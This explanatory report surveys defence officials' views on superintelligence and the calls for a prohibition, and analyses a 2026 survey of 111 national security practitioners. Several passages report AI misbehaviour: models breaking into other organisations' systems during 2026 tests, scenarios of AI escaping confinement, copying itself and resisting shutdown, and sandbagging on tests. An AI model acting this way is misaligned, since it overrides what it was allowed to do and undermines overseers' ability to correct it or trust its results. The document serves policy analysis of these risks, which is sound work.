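# What defence and national security officials think about superintelligence without safeguards and AI-enabled military power

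## Who the officials are and what they mean by superintelligence without safeguards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level knowledge and reasoning in all domains. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that significantly surpasses humans in essentially all cognitive tasks. Experts do not agree that any existing system is superintelligent. But retired generals, former defence and intelligence officials and a few people still in government have taken public positions on whether anyone should build superintelligence before showing that people can control it, and on who would hold the military power it brought. Most of them are American.

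### Two loose terms

The idea of superintelligence dates back to at least the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses nearly the same definition in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

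The term "AGI" has a less settled meaning than "superintelligence". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper against loosening AI rules in the name of security, collects rival definitions, including OpenAI's, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) calls it "a loosely defined term". The definition that matters most for officials is probably the one that Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist now at the research organisation RAND, gave a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) spoke of "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". That definition covers much of what others call superintelligence, and much official writing with "AGI" in the title is about both.

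There may also be no single day on which a system becomes superintelligent, so an official who waits for an agreed threshold before making plans could wait forever. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls AI capabilities "spiky". He thinks the best models are already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still make common-sense mistakes.

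### Why officials plan for something that does not exist

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent. He argued that this was plausible and would have profound consequences, which together were enough to justify a plan, though he did not claim that it was about to happen.

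Security officials are used to preparing for events they can't predict. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that security leaders seldom choose their problems. The attacks of September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back to a region he was trying to leave. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) concedes that the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, but argues that the government should still think through the problem before anyone reaches it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, says policymakers should take precautions even though nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it.

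Some planning has already begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players on a mock National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. In Canada, *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

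The weakness of this argument is that "plausible and terrible" also describes many things that no defence ministry plans for, so it depends on how plausible superintelligence is. But part of the argument holds even if the sceptics are right about the technology. A rival government may steal, sabotage or strike because it believes a decisive breakthrough is near, and its neighbours would have to deal with what it does.

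### Three things people mean by "safeguards"

Safeguards are the technical, operational and legal measures meant to keep an AI system within the limits set by accountable people. Because the term is so broad, officials who warn about superintelligence "without safeguards" can mean that quite different measures are missing.

One meaning is the absence of scientific assurance that the system will obey. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 uses this sense. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises the statement as a call to prohibit development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Specialists call the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers and operators intend alignment. A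 superintelligence proven to carry out its owner's orders exactly would pass this test, but it could still run on servers that a foreign service can break into, and its owner could still be someone whom no court or parliament can overrule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, fears roughly this. In a post quoted by CBS News, he wrote that if the companies do learn to control superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

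Other people use "safeguards" to mean working limits, such as sealed networks, human sign-off, logs and an off switch that somebody has tested. For example, an intelligence agency could keep a superintelligent codebreaker on machines with no outside connection and have two officers read every output before it leaves the room. The arrangement might hold for years, but nobody would learn from it how the system would behave if it were connected to an outside network. If the agency hid the programme from the legislature, nobody outside would check what the two officers asked for. Limits also have to be switched on. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails, ABC News reports.

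In the remaining sense, which is legal, a superintelligence lacks safeguards if no law or overseer binds its owner. Legal safeguards don't guarantee technical ones. A defence ministry could run its superintelligence under a statute, with an independent inspector who may order a halt at any time, and comply in full. Its engineers may still not know whether the system shares the goals they tried to give it, its containment may leak, and it may not turn off when the inspector orders them to shut it down.

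Two officials can therefore endorse the same sentence about safeguards but want different things from it. One might want a treaty and the other a testing laboratory. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, leans towards testing. He and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrote the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which focuses on the government's lack of a dedicated, independent capacity for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems. Such a capacity would show whether limits work and might partly provide scientific assurance, but it would do very little to restrain an owner whose system passed every test and who then used it however they liked.

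### Who is speaking

Serving officials normally state their government's policy in public, whatever they privately think. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". An active-duty officer who thinks imperfect alignment is the greater risk is unlikely to say so in an official speech, so silence about that risk is poor evidence that an officer isn't worried about it.

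Officials also publish personal articles with a disclaimer. Ben Zweibelson, who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, wrote *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Marine Corps University's press. He expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade and argues that conventional military frameworks can neither contain nor manage it. According to the article's disclaimer, this is his own view, so it can't be cited as Space Command's position.

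Former officials can say what they like, but most go on to board seats, advisory posts or think-tank jobs, and some lend their names to campaigns. Richard Danzig, Bill Clinton's Navy secretary, sits on RAND's board, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Mitre spent over a decade in the Defense Department before he moved to RAND. Shanahan wrote the foreword to a survey that the Future of Life Institute helped fund, and the same institute runs the petition against superintelligence. The survey's publisher says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Others move from industry into government. Teddy Collins, who co-hosted the Danzig interview, spent five years at DeepMind before he joined the Biden White House and helped write its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. These ties do not show that anyone is insincere, but they mean the speakers have other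 interests at stake.

The people in this debate also form a small circle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, thanks Danzig (a former Navy secretary), Mitre (a RAND director) and Kokotajlo (an AI forecaster) for their comments. When the three agree, they may not have reached their views independently.

What officials know depends on their careers. Uniformed officers have commanded people, fielded equipment and seen it fail, so they are worth hearing on whether a human can supervise a fast system under fire. Civilian defence officials such as Danzig work on strategy, budgets and law, so they know more about who has the authority to give an order and who can refuse it. Intelligence chiefs estimate what rivals are building and what they intend. Those estimates bear directly on the argument about a race with China, though outsiders can rarely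 check the evidence. Rank in any of these services doesn't qualify someone to judge whether alignment is solvable, and generals rely on scientists for that like everyone else. The word "practitioner" is broader than these three groups and covers anyone who does or did national security work, including advisers and technical experts.

The form of a statement matters about as much as who makes it. People who sign a statement publicly endorse a text somebody else wrote and put some of their reputation at stake, but their signatures don't show which clause they cared about, or why. In a speech, officials give their reasons, usually to an audience they have chosen. Testimony is better evidence of a considered view because it goes on the legislature's record and lawmakers can press the witness on it. Even then, the view may be the witness's own and not their institution's. Mitre, for example, notes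 in his written statement that the opinions are his and not RAND's.

An anonymous survey may pick up doubts that a serving official would never voice in public, because respondents don't risk losing a clearance or a consulting contract. But they also don't have to defend their answers, and a reader cannot find out whether the most alarmed respondent was a retired general or an academic. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge a further limit in their survey. They recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which tends to bring in people who already think AI is important. Their percentages describe 111 people based in the United States and can't be generalised to "the military".

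### RAND's five problems

Officials and their advisers share a five-item checklist for AGI. Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd published it at RAND in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month. Some items are more relevant to superintelligence without safeguards than others.

The first item on the list is "wonder weapons", by which Mitre means a capability that arrives suddenly and decides a conflict. His example is such skill at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back. This is the central military concern, because a state with such a weapon would hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals with acceptable losses. Whoever gave the orders inside that state would hold the same advantage.

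"Systemic shifts" are slower changes in what wins wars. AGI might, for instance, favour those who hide over those who search, or mass over precision. Mitre draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. The two entries have conflicting implications for how much speed matters. If AGI produces wonder weapons, arriving second could be fatal, so speed matters more than almost anything else. Speed matters much less if Horowitz's lesson holds, because a country that gets AGI some months late with better-prepared forces may come out ahead. CNAS (2026) examines the same uncertainty for Washington and Beijing, in scenarios ranging from neither having AGI to both having it.

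"Empowered nonexperts" is the fear that AGI becomes a "malicious mentor" that walks amateurs through making a virulent computer worm or a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre adds that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it. This fear is only partly relevant here, since it requires only a capable model and a malicious user, not superintelligence or a model that disobeys. But the more officials fear amateurs, the stronger their case for keeping powerful models in very few hands.

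"Artificial entities" refers to loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Mitre describes an AGI that escapes confinement, acts across cyberspace on goals its designers never intended and, at the extreme, resists being turned off. The last entry, "instability", concerns the AGI race. Nations respond to what they think a rival is about to achieve, so a mistaken belief about AGI could set off an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack even if nobody has built one.

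In a briefing a few months later, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that rushes to get the wonder weapon first frightens its rivals and has less time to test whether the system obeys.

But the list omits what a superintelligence would do to the balance of power inside the country that owns it. All five entries concern threats from foreign states, criminals, machines or the AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), another paper written with national security in mind, sorts the dangers into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI, and has the same omission. An obedient superintelligence controlled by one president or one company would satisfy most of these concerns.

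### How near it is, as of late 2026

There is no agreement on when superintelligence will arrive, and the estimates change quickly. The AI Futures Project built its April 2025 scenario around superintelligence in 2027, then moved its forecast to 2034 at the end of 2025, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports. In September 2026 CBS News gave the group's range as one to ten years. Turner said "a year to 18 months" in October. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting for Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts think it may come as soon as 2027. Most practitioners in the institute's survey expect it in the later 2030s. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that today's systems are "nowhere near" general human ability, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects that even matching the full range of human skills will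 take years, if not decades.

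## Former officials who call for a halt or for conditions

Some former officials want nobody to build superintelligence until someone has shown that people can control it. They think this order matters more than the date it is built. Others would let companies keep building, as long as laws, tests and outside auditors constrain what the systems do.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The text doesn't specify a law or an enforcer, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

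The statement's preamble supports AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, and opposes only systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Most of the AI that armed forces use today would stay legal, so an official can sign the statement and still want the Pentagon to buy AI faster.

The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, and it has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The two most senior American security figures on the list are Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Mullen is a retired navy admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Rice was Obama's national security adviser from 2013 to 2017. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), names both, and Mullen is the only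 retired general or admiral it mentions. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, also found both names on the statement's front page soon after the launch. The press release quotes about a dozen supporters, but not Mullen or Rice, and does not give their reasons for signing.

Two less famous signatories from the security world gave reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, says that until developers and their funders know that such a technology can't escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, says that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". Wolfsthal's condition is looser than the one in the statement he signed, which requires scientists in general to agree that the system is controllable.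 He requires only that developers and their funders know this, so a company's sincere confidence in its own product might be enough. "Unleashed" could also mean released to the world rather than built in a laboratory.

The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

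The institute published the statement with a poll of Americans that is relevant to the condition about public buy-in. According to Fortune (2025), 64 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the other 95 percent must include people who would accept a race with some rules and people who have no opinion. The 64 percent is better evidence, although the institute was campaigning for that answer. The poll also covers only one country, and the statement doesn't specify whether the public in China or Britain has to agree too.

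It is also not entirely clear what the prohibition would cover. The statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most", a lower threshold that a system could reach years earlier. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general. If Congress prohibited "super intelligence" in that sense, the ban would cover all AI, including routine software such as the Pentagon's mail-sorting system.

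### Des Browne's case for a ban

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has argued the case much more fully than any of the Americans. In December 2025 he helped lead a group of more than 100 British parliamentarians who backed a campaign by ControlAI, a pressure group. They argued that superintelligent AI could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons", according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. By July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported, and ControlAI claims another 30 or more in Canada. The campaign's proposals go well beyond the one-sentence statement. A peer told the House of Lords that they include bans on deliberate superintelligence development and on certain dangerous capabilities, safety demonstrations before deployment, and a licensing system for advanced AI (Parallel Parliament,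 *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Browne set out his own reasons in 2026, as he retired from the Lords, in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The article is his personal view, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. For much of his government career, he thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity. He now considers superintelligence a threat of similar scale, and in one passage calls it a greater threat than the one the world saw in 1945.

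His main reason is that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent". A warhead can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and he expects a superintelligence to be able to do all three. A country that built one would be handing control of the most powerful weapon in history to the weapon itself. He adds that avoiding nuclear disaster has taken luck as well as statecraft, even with people firmly in charge of the weapons.

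Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He values the country's AI Security Institute, but it tests models only when companies volunteer them and can't protect anyone from a system built abroad.

In a milder endorsement on the campaign's home page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, he says that "control must come first" and worries about "tools that outpace our ability to govern them". The word "tools" fits poorly with his later argument that superintelligence wouldn't be a tool. He advises the campaign he is endorsing, according to RUSI's profile *Lord Des Browne*, which also lists him as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That role may be why he draws on nuclear history. He also came to the subject through the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, on which he sat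 during its 2023 inquiry, according to its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

### Mark Beall's two positions

Five months before the statement came out, Beall gave a talk with a different emphasis. In the published summary, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), he ranks AGI above nuclear threats and great-power competition as the challenge of the era, and thinks the United States may have only three years to act. His three-part plan is to "protect" through export controls and deterrence, "promote" faster military adoption of AI, and "prepare" through openness between government and industry and diplomacy with China. He would accept nationalising the industry if necessary. He also fears that America will surrender "AGI dominance" to authoritarian regimes.

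Someone could hold these views and still sign a prohibition on superintelligence. They could want the United States to lead in AGI, use that lead to bargain with China, and stop there. But dominance in a technology is only worth having if its owner can control it. The more Beall fears that China will dominate AGI, the more he assumes that somebody can control it, and the less his fear resembles Browne's.

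### Officials who want conditions instead

On 19 October 2026 the website Nevada News and Views published *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*, an opinion article by a submarine veteran. The site lists Santomauro (2026) only as the person who posted it, who may or may not be the veteran. The article doesn't give the writer's rank or list the boats they served on, so its authority comes from its argument and not from the writer's seniority.

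The veteran's two rules from life on a submarine are that a captain's authority is real but limited by law, and that bad news has to reach the captain fast. The article compares two disasters to show what happens when people ignore or follow these rules. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl in 1986 until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. After the US Navy lost the submarine *Thresher* and all 129 men aboard in 1963, it set up a safety certification programme called SUBSAFE within months, and it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

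The veteran's article spends more time on what governments already do with AI than on superintelligence. Its examples include police surveillance in Xinjiang and the disputed role of an Israeli system called Lavender in choosing targets. The veteran says the danger is speed without accountability, and asks lawmakers to require human control over force and independent auditing by statute, because an agency can quietly rewrite its own policy. The veteran also wants developers to build tamper-proof audit trails so that investigators can work out what a system did and who approved it.

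SUBSAFE is a good model for certifying dangerous machines, but the Navy created it after losing a submarine, a loss the Navy survived. Browne argues that humanity might not survive to investigate a failure of superintelligence. If he is right, a method that relies on learning from accidents is wrong for superintelligence, however well it works for submarines.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, also wants conditions. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* opens with the film in which a Soviet captain turns off the safety features on his torpedoes and one of them sinks his own ship. The former officer thinks the Pentagon risks something similar with general-purpose AI models, and proposes that testers measure each model's accuracy in the conditions of a particular mission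 and approve it for that use alone, rather than label it "safe for government". The standard would be the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing and human judgment over the use of force.

This would be hard to apply to a superintelligence, which by definition can do nearly everything and so has no single purpose to test it against. The former officer would prefer to have narrow, tested software do the work, with general models at most coordinating it. The Future of Life Institute similarly recommends controllable tools that solve specific problems.

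The two camps differ mainly over when restrictions should begin. Rules about use apply once somebody deploys a system, while the statement's signatories want to restrict its creation. The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026 happened during testing, before any user had asked for anything, so rules that apply only at deployment would not have prevented them.

### Testing the argument for waiting

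Browne, Wolfsthal and the statement all argue, roughly, that nobody should build a superintelligence until there is proof that it can be controlled. Their reasons are that nobody can yet show this, that the harm might be permanent if control failed, and that no state gains from a system it does not control.

Browne says there is "no technical means in sight" for controlling AI more intelligent than people, relying on the authority of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His argument requires only that nobody has demonstrated such control so far, which is much easier to defend. Evidence from existing systems doesn't settle the matter. A House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed current systems couldn't undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need. The briefing predates the break-ins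 of summer 2026, which showed that containment can fail, but not that people would be unable to stop a system. Even if people can stop a weak system, that is little evidence that they could stop a strong one.

But it's not obvious what would count as proof. The same briefing describes "sandbagging", in which an AI system hides what it can do by underperforming on tests. A good test result would be less reassuring the more capable the system is. Scientists would probably need a theory of why a design stays under control, and they might never find one. If they don't, "not before there is consensus" would mean never. Some signatories would be content with that, but Russell doesn't think that is what he signed.

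The best official support for the claim that loss of control could be permanent comes from the AI Security Institute. According to Westminster Brief, a speaker read the Lords a passage in which the institute wrote that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The passage includes no probability for that outcome.

The value of a delay depends heavily on what happens during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year delay reduces the world's welfare by 10 units, through late medicines and lost growth, and cuts the chance of a permanent catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent. The delay is worth it if the catastrophe is worse than 250 units, since 4 percent of 250 is 10. If researchers learn almost nothing and the chance falls only to 4.9 percent, the catastrophe has to be worse than 10,000 units. Someone who thinks the catastrophe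 is extinction may want to wait in both cases, while someone who expects a bad but recoverable failure would want to know who will pay for the safety research, since the case for waiting depends on its progress.

Browne writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, which is nearly true by definition. But governments act on what they believe. A president whose scientists promise a 90 percent chance of control may decide that the prize justifies the gamble, especially if he expects rivals to carry on regardless. So this part of the argument works only on governments that already accept that the technology can't be controlled. A treaty would be fairly easy if all the leading governments accepted this, but if even one didn't, they would lack the shared interest Browne's argument depends on.

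### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Browne cites the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Some of the scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He contrasts them with today's AI scientists, who have no such calculation. The Trinity calculation is the most useful part of the comparison because it shows what proof before building can look like when the physics is good enough. But Trinity would have failed the statement's test, because a small group did the calculations in secret and the public had no say.

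The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful for working out how to enforce a ban. Other countries can detect the tremors and fallout from a nuclear explosion, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large and expensive plants to make, whereas a thief who copies a finished AI model's files has the whole model. Governments also owned the bomb from the start, so a treaty between them covered everyone who mattered, but private companies build the leading AI models.

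Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that few companies can make. Beall's call for export controls depends on this bottleneck. The bottleneck limits who can train a model much more than who can run a stolen copy, and it will loosen if better methods let developers do the same training with fewer chips. Private ownership even makes a halt easier in one respect, because a government can order a company on its territory to stop, whereas nobody could order the United States to stop in 1945.

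Yvette Cooper, Britain's foreign secretary and one of the few serving ministers to make this argument, has used Hiroshima to argue that international rules for AI should come before a catastrophe, as Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI* reports. Browne goes further and calls for a ban, but both want governments to act before a catastrophe, which they failed to do with nuclear weapons.

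### Whether anyone could verify a ban

If the major powers signed a prohibition, inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one on the same kind of chips, perhaps in a building whose existence the owner denies. If they couldn't, each government would have to trust the others with its survival, which most would be unwilling to do.

Supporters usually reply by citing precedents. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a Cold War nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of the world's nations have ratified. The peer who listed ControlAI's proposals in the Lords cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and, according to Parallel Parliament, said that every country signed it within two years. That is wrong, as universal ratification took until 2009. Still, the protocol worked, and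 hostile states have agreed to control dangerous technologies before.

The precedents show that rivals can sign a treaty, but the doubt is whether anyone could check compliance with this one. Inspectors can count missiles and take samples at a chemical plant, but Browne doesn't describe what they would count in a data centre, and the statement doesn't contain an inspection scheme. The submarine veteran comes a little closer to addressing this by asking lawmakers to fund the testing and verification that international agreements will need, and so at least acknowledges that the methods aren't ready.

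A ban on superintelligence might work at home even if nobody could verify it abroad, because in open societies employees talk to journalists and courts can demand company documents. That seems to be the hope behind a British bill. Its sponsor concedes in an article for PoliticsHome that the bill may not produce an international agreement on its own, but expects it to force the government to face the threat before Britain chairs the G20 next year.

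## What 111 national security practitioners said in a 2026 survey

Articles and petitions show that some officials support a position, but not how many of their colleagues share it. The closest thing to a count is an anonymous survey that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, released in September 2026. Most of the 111 people who completed it expect human-level AI by the early 2030s. Half saw at least a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, but most gave low odds that AI would kill millions of people. The best-known result, that 61 percent think the risk of catastrophe has reached or passed their own limit, is based on answers from 56 people.

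### Who answered

IST began drafting questions in January 2026, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute. It sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents could claim $150. Sixteen of them answered in an interview instead of online, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to give more socially acceptable answers.

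Of the 111 respondents, 97 (about 87 percent) serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries and retired generals. The Defense Department is the most common employer, but only 47 percent of the 97, about 46 people, have worked there. That is 41 percent of the whole sample, a little less than the "nearly half of respondents" reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Technology or technology policy was named as an area of expertise by 55 percent, and defence, weapons or command and control by 35 percent. So the survey is mainly evidence about people who work on security policy.

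IST recruited respondents through its own contacts and people those contacts suggested, which matters more for some results than for others. Suppose 44 percent of all security officials had a particular worry about AI, and they were twice as likely as the rest to complete a 40-minute questionnaire about AI. Then 61 percent of respondents would express that worry. The same bias would hardly affect the most lopsided result, that 96 percent of respondents want humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, because the true figure would still be 92 percent. Where respondents were more evenly split, the bias could easily make a minority view look like the majority view.

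In their foreword to the survey, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST chief executive Philip Reiner write that they chose the sample size to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction. But a larger sample doesn't correct this kind of bias, because a thousand people from the same networks would probably lean the same way as the first hundred.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, funded the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology announced the project as a partnership with the campaign group in October 2025, the same month the group released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The announcement listed a catastrophic loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk among the subjects to study. A funder with other interests might have wanted to know more about other subjects, such as the consequences of falling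 behind China. But the funding doesn't make the answers false, since respondents were free to give low probabilities, and many did.

### Forecasts for AGI and superintelligence

IST asked when AGI and superintelligence would arrive. For each, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it arriving.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. Sixty-three percent expected it by that year, and 80 percent by 2035. The median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The median for superintelligence was 2038.

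Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put superintelligence about five years after AGI, although the median dates for the two, 2038 and 2032, are six years apart. The five-year gap and the dates can both be right if they calculated each person's gap first and then took the median. For example, one person might expect AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2038, another might expect them in 2032 and 2036, and a third in 2035 and 2040. The median dates are then 2032 and 2038, but the gaps are eight, four and five years, so the median gap is five.

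Twenty respondents, or 18 percent, said AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. It isn't clear whether the 2038 median includes them. If it doesn't, the typical respondent expects superintelligence somewhat later than 2038.

Some of these experts also struggled with probabilities in their forecasts. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 50 percent date later than their 90 percent date, and two more gave all three dates backwards. Together they made up about one in six respondents. IST kept their central estimates and discarded or reordered the rest, which seems reasonable, but the errors are a reason to treat the survey's other probabilities as rough impressions.

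Some respondents objected to basing policy on AGI and ASI. One wrote that they were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and another that the government could improve its capabilities without any view on when either would arrive. Several suspected AI companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these respondents "a vocal minority" but don't count them. The objectors have a point about ordinary procurement, because an agency buying a translation tool can check whether it works without predicting when AGI will arrive. Their advice is less useful to a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence, which needs some idea of how likely the technology is.

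### High odds of losing control, low odds of mass death

When IST asked for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent and clustered towards the ends of that range, so fairly few respondents answered near the median.

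The same group was much less pessimistic about catastrophe, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) defined as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. IST found that 26 percent put the probability at 10 percent or higher, and 40 percent put it at 5 percent or higher. Most of the others chose lower ranges, typically from 1 to just under 5 percent. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

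These answers are consistent only if most losses of control are survivable. A respondent who gave 33 percent to AI operating outside human control and 3 percent to a catastrophe must think that at most one loss of control in eleven would kill 10 million people. The share is even lower if part of the 3 percent covers terrorists using an AI they control to make a virus. The most likely explanation is that many respondents counted fairly mild failures, such as an AI agent that breaks out of a test and runs until somebody shuts it down. Others may have been thinking of a slower loss of control, since 39 percent ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats.

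The press release complicates this by saying the question was about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents saw those words, mild failures don't count, and the gap between the two sets of answers is harder to explain. Respondents would have to hold the possible but unusual view that AI could escape control permanently and still probably not kill very many people.

Some accounts of the survey also misstated the 33 percent figure, which was a median probability. The press release presented it as a share of respondents, writing that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human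 control within ten years. But at least half of them put the chance at one in three or lower. The headline on DiMolfetta's article, that dozens of officials saw at least a 10 percent chance, was closer to the data.

Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. IST also asked the 42 people who chose to answer its cybersecurity questions whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, 26 percent (about 11 people) were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built. The report's opening discussion doesn't mention that only these 42 people saw the question.

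The July answers predate the public reports that AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results, and she is probably right. The July answers could serve as a baseline if IST repeats the survey, but IST would have to ask the same people or recruit new ones in the same way. Otherwise, a change in the numbers might only reflect a change in who answered.

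### The 61 percent

IST's most quoted figure comes from comparing each respondent's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 with the highest probability they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

Respondents disagreed widely about the limit. Thirty-five percent set it below 1 percent, while 26 percent would accept 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a figure.

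Only 56 of the 111 practitioners gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of those, 25 (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16 percent) put both in the same range, and 22 (39 percent) put the risk in a lower range. The 34 people who put the risk in the same range as their limit or a higher one make up 61 percent of the 56, but only 31 percent of the 111.

The other 55 people did not give a number, so the share of the whole sample who think the risk is at or above their limit could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the 55 think so, to 80 percent, if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey results are consistent with most values in between, and people who decline to give a number may well differ from people who give one.

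The result also depends on whether the nine people who chose the same range for the risk and their limit count as at or above that limit. IST asked respondents to pick ranges, so someone who chose "one percent to under five percent" for both might think the risk is 1 percent and the limit 4. Strictly, the survey shows that between 45 and 61 percent of the 56 are at or above their limit.

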